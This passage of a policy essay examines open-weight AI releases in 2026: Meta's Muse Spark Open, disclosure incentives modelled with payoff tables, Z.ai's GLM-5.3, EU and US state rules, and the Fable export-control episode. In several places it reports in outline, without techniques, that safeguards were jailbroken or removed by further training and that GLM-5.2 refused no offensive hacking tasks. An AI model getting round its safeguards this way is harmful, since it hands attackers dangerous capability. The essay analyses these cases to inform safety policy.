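| The extra training makes refusals hard to remove | Results of attempts to remove them, with the cost | That it had added safety training; no mention of such attempts |
| The open version lacks some dangerous abilities | Its scores beside those of the hosted version | Nothing on this |
| Other open models are already as dangerous | A comparison with the best of them, all without refusals | Nothing on this |
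| The thresholds have changed | The old and new thresholds, with reasons | That the model met the thresholds of a framework with a new name |

Refusals that withstand tampering would be the hardest to demonstrate. Independent teams quickly defeated the tamper-resistant safeguards that Casper and colleagues reviewed, so Meta would have had to achieve something new. "Strong safeguards" probably means only that the model refuses well as released.

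The comparison with other open models is more promising, and Meta's earlier figures support it. Kimi K3 scored higher than the original Muse Spark on three of the six tests in the table above, although the scores come from two documents and the test conditions may differ. In April, Meta also compared Muse Spark with three open models, unnamed in its summary, on the practical obstacles facing attackers. The best of them scored 56.3 on biological threats, compared with 50.0 for Muse Spark, and both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led only on chemical threats, by 66.7 to 53.3.

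On these numbers, someone planning a biological attack could already have downloaded a model about as helpful as Muse Spark in April. Publishing the weights in October may have added little to that danger, even if the model's total risk without safeguards was "high". This is the best argument for the release, and Meta could have made it openly. Meta would still have needed current scores for version 1.2 and a separate argument for chemistry. It would also have needed to address cybersecurity, where its models had improved enough between April and July to change their rating, and to admit that the release relied on other companies having taken the same risk first.

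Meta had offered Muse Spark models as a service for months before releasing any of their weights, so it could also have described what malicious customers tried to do and how often its monitoring caught them. The announcement includes no such findings, although gathering them is the main advantage of hosting a model first.

### Promises and practice

In version 2 of the framework, Meta promised to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed, "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". Each report would explain the ratings, tests, safeguards, access given to evaluators, and reasons for deployment. Meta also promised to update a report promptly if a change in circumstances, such as a move from closed deployment to open release, materially affected its risk assessment.

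On the day it released Muse Spark Open, Meta had published a model card and promised the rest of the documentation. The policy sets no deadline for "timely" or "promptly", so Meta could argue that a report published some weeks later would keep its promise. Meta had acted similarly in the spring. Its 8 April post presented the Muse Spark report, but the report is dated 28 April, which may be the date of a revision.

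The delay matters more in October than it did in April. If an outside expert had found a serious mistake in the April report, Meta could still have restricted the hosted model, but it can't recall published weights. A company that intends to publish weights should finish the report first, and policies that now treat open and closed releases alike should probably set stricter timing rules for open ones.

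The policy's wording can also exempt smaller models from the reporting requirement. Glimmer was exempt because it was weaker than Muse Spark. If "frontier" means close to the best model Meta has built, the threshold will rise every time Meta builds a better one, and its open models could remain exempt even as they become more dangerous. A fixed threshold for ability in each dangerous area would avoid this.

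Meta's changes to the name of its policy make its record harder to follow. It assessed Muse Spark Open under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the policy's third title in less than two years. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, then judged in October that a successor met the requirements for open release. Between those dates, the model, the framework's name and the range of competing models had all changed. It is reasonable to revise a policy as models improve, but outsiders cannot tell which of these changes led to the different decision unless Meta sets out the old and new thresholds together.

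They also have to trust the people who decide. Under version 2, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk set a model's risk level before safeguards, and either of them can approve its deployment. Wang, the chief AI officer, also leads the effort to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's internal governance staff periodically review the process, its board oversees it, and the policy protects employees who report violations. These are useful checks on carelessness, but none gives an outsider the power to delay a release.

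### Meta's reasons and its critics

Zuckerberg's main argument for openness is that concentrated power is more dangerous than widespread access, and he applies it to more than downloadable weights. In a September interview, reported in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he criticised laboratories that train more advanced models and don't release them at all. Some readers saw a contradiction when Meta kept its own strongest model, Muse Wonder, proprietary a few weeks later. The decision conflicts with his criticism less than it seems to, because Meta did launch Muse Wonder, and people outside the company can at least use a hosted model. But if the danger is that a few companies control the best AI, they still control it when they rent out access.

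Wang's reason was more national. Kitson reports that Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to stay centred in the United States. Wang also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, and welcomes this. Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach with Mythos Preview, whose terms excluded Chinese firms. Wang may be right that developers everywhere will build on somebody's open model, and that an American one with published tests is better than a rival with none. But this argument depends partly on the quality of the published tests, which is a strong reason not to release the model before its report.

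Meta has had a commercial interest in its release decisions throughout this history. Fortune (2026) notes that the Llama models gave Meta influence over how others built AI while competitors earned more by selling access, and that over the past year the company had mixed open and proprietary releases. Muse Spark Open's licence has limited commercial terms, and many developers pay nothing. A company that earns most of its money elsewhere can afford to give away a model that its rivals would like to sell. A commercial motive doesn't refute Meta's safety argument or that of Anthropic, which profits from secrecy.

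Meta withheld Voicebox because of the risk of misuse, and its April report was detailed enough for others to use against it. Critics who regard every open release as reckless should acknowledge both facts. Critics who say Meta isn't open enough also have a point, since it generally keeps its best work to itself. A more specific complaint is that Meta measured how dangerous Muse Spark was without safeguards, accepted that danger because of the safeguards, and then published a later version in a form that lets people remove them. Meta has not yet answered this complaint in its announcements.

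Meta will face the same choice again. According to Constantin, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when it launched the model in September. If it decides to release them, it can publish the full report first, including what happened when its staff tried to remove the safeguards through further training.

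## Norms, competition and law: what makes companies disclose

Meta wrote the policy that let it publish the weights of Muse Spark Open before the full safety report. Whether a company discloses more than its own policy specifies depends largely on what its competitors do and what governments require.

### Why a norm against release is fragile

A rule is written down and someone has the authority to enforce it, whereas a norm is a shared expectation that people follow mainly because others do and because others will think less of them if they don't. Computer security researchers follow a norm when they report a flaw to its maker before publishing it, which usually means waiting a few weeks. A company that follows a norm against publishing the weights of dangerous models gives up far more. It loses customers and influence, while everyone shares the benefit of its caution. That benefit disappears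 as soon as one other company publishes a comparable model, because attackers need only one.

Suppose two companies, North and South, have equally dangerous models. If only one releases its weights, it gains $50 million in business and the other loses $10 million in customers. If both release, each gains $20 million. Any release also leads to misuse that costs each company $30 million through stricter regulation and public distrust, whether one or both release. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, with North's first.

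| | South withholds | South releases |
|---|---|---|
| North withholds | 0, 0 | −40, +20 |
| North releases | +20, −40 | −10, −10 |

If South withholds, North gains $20 million by releasing and nothing by withholding. If South releases, North loses $10 million by releasing and $40 million by withholding. North therefore does better by releasing in both cases. South can reason the same way, so both release, and each ends up $10 million worse off than if both had withheld. A government would have to fine North more than $30 million for releasing to make withholding the better choice whatever South does.

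Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one company can reward another's restraint by also holding back. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs did this when they matched OpenAI's release schedule for GPT-2, but two graduate students could still publish a full-size copy of the model.

Now suppose both companies have released their models and are deciding whether to publish what they know about misuse. Testing the model and publishing the results costs a company $10 million, including the bad press. Defenders use each report to prevent some misuse, which saves both companies $6 million each.

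| | South discloses | South stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| North discloses | −8, −8 | −14, −4 |
| North stays silent | −4, −14 | −10, −10 |

Staying silent is still more profitable, but only by $4 million, so a modest fine or one large customer that insists on seeing a report could change the decision. Defenders can also still use North's report if South publishes nothing. These numbers are invented, and a company with terrible test results might lose much more than $10 million by publishing them. But disclosure will usually cost less than withholding a finished model, so it is more realistic to ask for disclosure from companies that don't trust each other.

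### How long one company's restraint lasted

The spread of hacking ability in 2026 resembled what the first table shows. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it did so because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Z.ai published the weights two weeks later.

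In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on software by itself. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. If the two models are roughly equal, open-weight models caught up in under five months, whereas a one-year gap would have lasted until spring 2027.

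The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells access to competing models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous. Z.ai's own figures suggest that GLM-5.3 was not quite at the frontier. It scored slightly higher than the best closed models at finding flaws, but KIberblick notes that it was still worse at turning them into working attacks.

Anthropic's restraint was still useful because its partners had months to look for flaws before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. But Anthropic could not decide how long this head start would last, because that depended on the fastest developer willing to publish.

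The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed having the option to slow development, but only if other leading companies stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. The reviewers called the weaker pledges a "moving goalpost". The criticism is fair, but a company in North's position has little reason to keep a promise its rivals never made.

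### What open-weight developers publish about misuse

Chinese companies now make many of the most widely used open-weight models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites a Stanford analysis in which Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. What Chinese companies say about misuse therefore affects people well beyond China.

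The table compares what several developers have published alongside open-weight models.

| Model | What the developer published about misuse with the model |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | Nothing in the model card, which covers intended uses, licence and training data |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI (July 2026) | Nothing in the model card about how people could misuse it |
| GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (August 2026) | Scores on three hacking benchmarks and a statement that the ability grew faster than expected; no refusal tests |
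| gpt-oss, from OpenAI (August 2025) | Tests of versions trained for harm, with comparisons and a partly published outside review |
| Gemma 3, from Google (March 2025) | A summary of tests of knowledge about dangerous substances, with a finding of low risk but no scores |

The American models are older, and OpenAI has not published the weights of its strongest systems, so the table compares developers' reporting habits more than their models. It also covers only what developers released with each model, which leaves out later publications such as DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* on its R1 model. Tse and colleagues cite that paper when they warn that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still jailbreak the model.

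In its model card, DeepSeek (2026) recommends V4 for everyday uses such as answering questions. For people who download the weights, the card's entry on acceptable use refers only to the MIT licence, which lists no forbidden uses. The card's headings closely match those of the documentation form in the EU's code of practice, so European rules probably influenced what DeepSeek wrote. That form covers a model's design, licence, intended uses and data, but not how much the model would help a criminal.

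In a footnote about a coding test that includes some cybersecurity tasks, Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports how often rival models refused a task or handed it to a weaker model. Of 80 tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one and handed over 13, and GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked ten. The card gives no such figure for Kimi K3, so readers can't tell whether it has safeguards comparable to those that lowered its rivals' scores.

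Z.ai disclosed more in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, which warns that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" and reports that the score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4. Z.ai also delayed releasing the model's open weights and publicly cited safety as the reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory doing so. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a disinterested source.

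Z.ai's security partners evaluated the model during those two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but the model card doesn't report what they found. Z.ai also described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, and the tests by Fasano and colleagues suggest it was weak.

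Alibaba is a partial exception too. Casper and colleagues note that it released Qwen3Guard, an optional separate model that businesses can use to screen requests and answers. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with being more open than its peers about how often its models misbehave on their own, which is a different danger from deliberate misuse.

The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek an F. The French company Mistral also got an F and finished last overall, so the divide isn't simply between Chinese and Western companies. The grades draw on evidence collected by 3 June, before GLM-5.3, and partly on a questionnaire. Z.ai returned it, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not.

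Casper and colleagues suggest that developers who report nothing may not be using the relevant safeguards, may be using them without saying so, or may be waiting for better ones. In China, some testing takes place outside the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025. CAICT rated nine of them medium risk but anonymised most of its reported results, so someone choosing between two of the models could not tell which carried more risk.

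Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that the Chinese government's rules for generative AI focused on matters such as content control and user rights. Tse and colleagues report that, more recently, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee has urged developers and open-source communities to tell users about the risks of downloaded models and to specify prohibited uses.

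Outsiders can supply some of what a developer leaves out. On 23 July 2026, four days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, the British and American governments' testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. On the test of building attacks, it never gained full control of the target program, the most serious result, which the strongest models achieved on about half the tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of work.

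These results were more informative than anything on misuse in Moonshot's card, and they made the model look less alarming than its general scores might suggest. But the institutes called them preliminary, and they covered only cybersecurity. The public also sees such results only if governments choose to publish them. In June, US officials told CAISI, the American institute, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. CAISI nevertheless published assessments of three Chinese models between July and September. If the instruction still applies to American models, the public will learn more about the dangers of foreign models than of domestic ones.

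### What the current rules require

Governments and companies have agreed on several sets of rules since 2024. They differ in whom they cover and in how much has to be public.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What they must publish | Are open weights exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 (voluntary) | Sixteen companies at first, including Meta, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Zhipu | A safety framework that sets limits for severe risks, and information on how they apply it | No |
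| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models sold or offered in the EU | A summary of training data; for models with systemic risk, signatories of the code also publish summaries of their safety framework and model report where necessary | Partly, but not for models with systemic risk |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Basic facts about each new model; the larger companies add a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | No |
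| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers, defined much as in California | Largely the same as in California | No |
| US voluntary testing framework, June 2026 | Companies with the most capable models | Nothing; companies give the government early access | It reportedly doesn't cover them so far |

The Seoul commitments are the clearest test of what promises achieve without enforcement. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. Many leading Western companies published frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that it still had no framework. It has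 since written one with Concordia AI, which recommends good practice to developers in general but does not commit Z.ai to following it.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Someone who substantially modifies an open model can legally become its provider and take on some of these duties.

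However, most of this information goes to the Commission. Companies that sign the code do not have to publish summaries unless doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. Regulators may therefore know much more about a model than the people who download it. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

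California's law does the most for public disclosure. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment no later than the day it makes a new frontier model available, and must say how far outside evaluators took part. It can remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must say what kind of information it removed and why. The state can fine it up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. But a company can put these summaries in a model card, so Meta could probably satisfy the law with the card for Muse Spark Open and publish its full report later.

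New York's law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates a state office to oversee developers. Both laws could lose force under the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026 that would override state laws on AI development but require independent audits of leading developers.

Neither state law specifically requires developers to test a model after someone has removed its safeguards, which is the result that matters most for open weights. The laws' thresholds are also a poor guide to danger. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to later training, yet its score for building attacks more than doubled. A threshold based on computing power could miss such a change, and one based on revenue exempts a small company from the risk assessment however capable its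 model is. California would also struggle to enforce a fine against a foreign developer with no business in the state.

The voluntary US framework has a bigger gap. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models up to 30 days before general release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the resulting framework reviews certain closed models but has not so far covered open ones. If the government can test only some models before release, it should prioritize open ones, because it can still restrict a hosted model after finding a problem.

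Law seems to affect what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that some of these documents lacked measurable limits and truly independent audits. Companies often do no more than the text of a legal requirement calls for, so the wording matters a great deal, as it did when NeurIPS asked researchers for impact statements without setting a standard for them.

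### Did Anthropic pay for its candour?

A company may also worry that admitting a danger will lead the government to act against it. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 is the most important case so far.

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similar in ability to Mythos Preview, a model it had considered too dangerous for general release. Unlike Mythos Preview, Fable had strict safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety, the order reportedly followed warnings that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The government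 lifted the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June and on Fable on 30 June.

One reading is that the government punished Anthropic for being honest. Anthropic had spent months warning publicly how dangerous such a model could be, so officials were bound to react when someone got past the safeguards. It also said that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, raises the possibility that a different political communications strategy would have avoided the crisis. A rival that discloses less might conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

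The contrast with open models seems to support this reading. On 16 June, while Fable was unavailable, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The nonprofit SaferAI later found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its tests. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model, and no government could switch it off. But the two cases are not equivalent, because GLM-5.2 was a weaker model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put its hacking ability about level with a closed model from February.

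The other reading is that the government responded to the danger itself. Anthropic had judged that this level of ability was too risky for the public without strong safeguards. The Center for AI Safety argues that if people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable might have posed a risk that would prompt intervention in any other industry. On this view, the disclosure worked as it should, because it helped officials understand the danger when the safeguards failed. The government later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol model, which suggests that capability mattered more than anything Anthropic had said.

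The second reading better explains why the government acted. Outsiders found the jailbreak, so silence would not have protected Anthropic from it, and a company that had hidden the danger might have faced a harsher response. But the first reading may better predict what other companies will do. Kahn describes a licensing system that officials deny exists and whose rules they seem to make up as they go. Under such a system, a company can't tell whether a frank report will help or hurt it, so cautious lawyers will usually recommend saying less.

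The government could reduce this fear by publishing its criteria and promising not to treat a weakness more harshly because the company reported it first. By July, the government was reportedly working with leading laboratories on voluntary cybersecurity standards so that companies would know what to expect. Anthropic was also working with the government, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way of judging how serious a jailbreak is.

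### Graded rules between open and closed

Özcan and colleagues want governments and developers to stop treating release as a choice between fully open and fully closed. They propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could remain freely downloadable. For a more dangerous one, a developer could give the weights only to verified researchers, as some medical databases do with patient data, or let researchers work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to open at all. Government testing institutes would develop the risk limits and test methods and coordinate them internationally, because downloads cross borders.

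Tse and colleagues propose a similar range of options. They add that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because filters and account checks don't prevent misuse of a private copy. This lower limit follows from comparing the models as people will be able to use them, though open-source developers may see it as discrimination. Tse and colleagues would allow the limit to be raised if outside testers and defenders show that they can contain the risk.

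Developers and users of open models raise several serious objections to such rules, including that they take useful tools away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Z.ai makes the same case for GLM-5.3. It says in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot. Both sides are right about part of the problem. Like Zuckerberg's argument for open weights, the objection supports giving defenders a head start, which a graded system can do.

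Another objection is that customers can lose access to a closed model because of a decision they had no part in, as happened when Anthropic's customers lost Fable overnight. Kahn reports that many businesses, especially in Europe, responded by looking for alternatives, including open models that nobody can switch off. This is a strong reason to keep good open models available, but a weaker reason to publish the most dangerous ones, since most businesses don't need a model that can break into networks.

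Open-source developers can also point out that restrictions bind only those who accept them. If American companies must verify every researcher while a Chinese competitor publishes its weights to everyone, the rules may move users to the competitor without making anyone safer. Verification can also fail, as it did with Meta's LLaMA, and small developers may not be able to afford it. These objections are strongest against rules about release, for the reason the first payoff table shows.

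Objections about foreign competition are much weaker against disclosure rules. A government could require any developer of an open-weight model above a certain level of ability to publish its misuse test results, including those with the safeguards removed, before releasing the weights. The results would still be useful if a foreign competitor refused to publish its own. Hosting companies could help enforce the requirement, because even foreign developers depend on them to reach customers. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 already requires a security review before any organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue can offer the model as a service. Large hosts could set a condition in return by refusing to offer a powerful new model until its developer has published a proper misuse statement.
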